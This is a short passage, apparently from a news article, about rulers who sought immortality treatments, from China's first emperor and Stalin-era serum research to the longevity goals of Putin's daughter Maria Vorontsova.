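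Rulers have believed in such treatments before. China's first emperor took mercury, and Bozrova counts six other Chinese rulers who died from elixirs of immortality. Stalin's government backed Alexander Bogomolets, who developed a serum meant to slow ageing. He won a Stalin Prize in 1941 and died in 1946, aged 65.

Putin's elder daughter, the endocrinologist Maria Vorontsova, has a more modest first goal. She wants people to reach 85 or 90 before scientists try to break through the biological limits, according to a Hebrew-language report in Ynet (Navot, 2026). Putin is 74, so even if he lived to 90, he would still need a successor by 2042.
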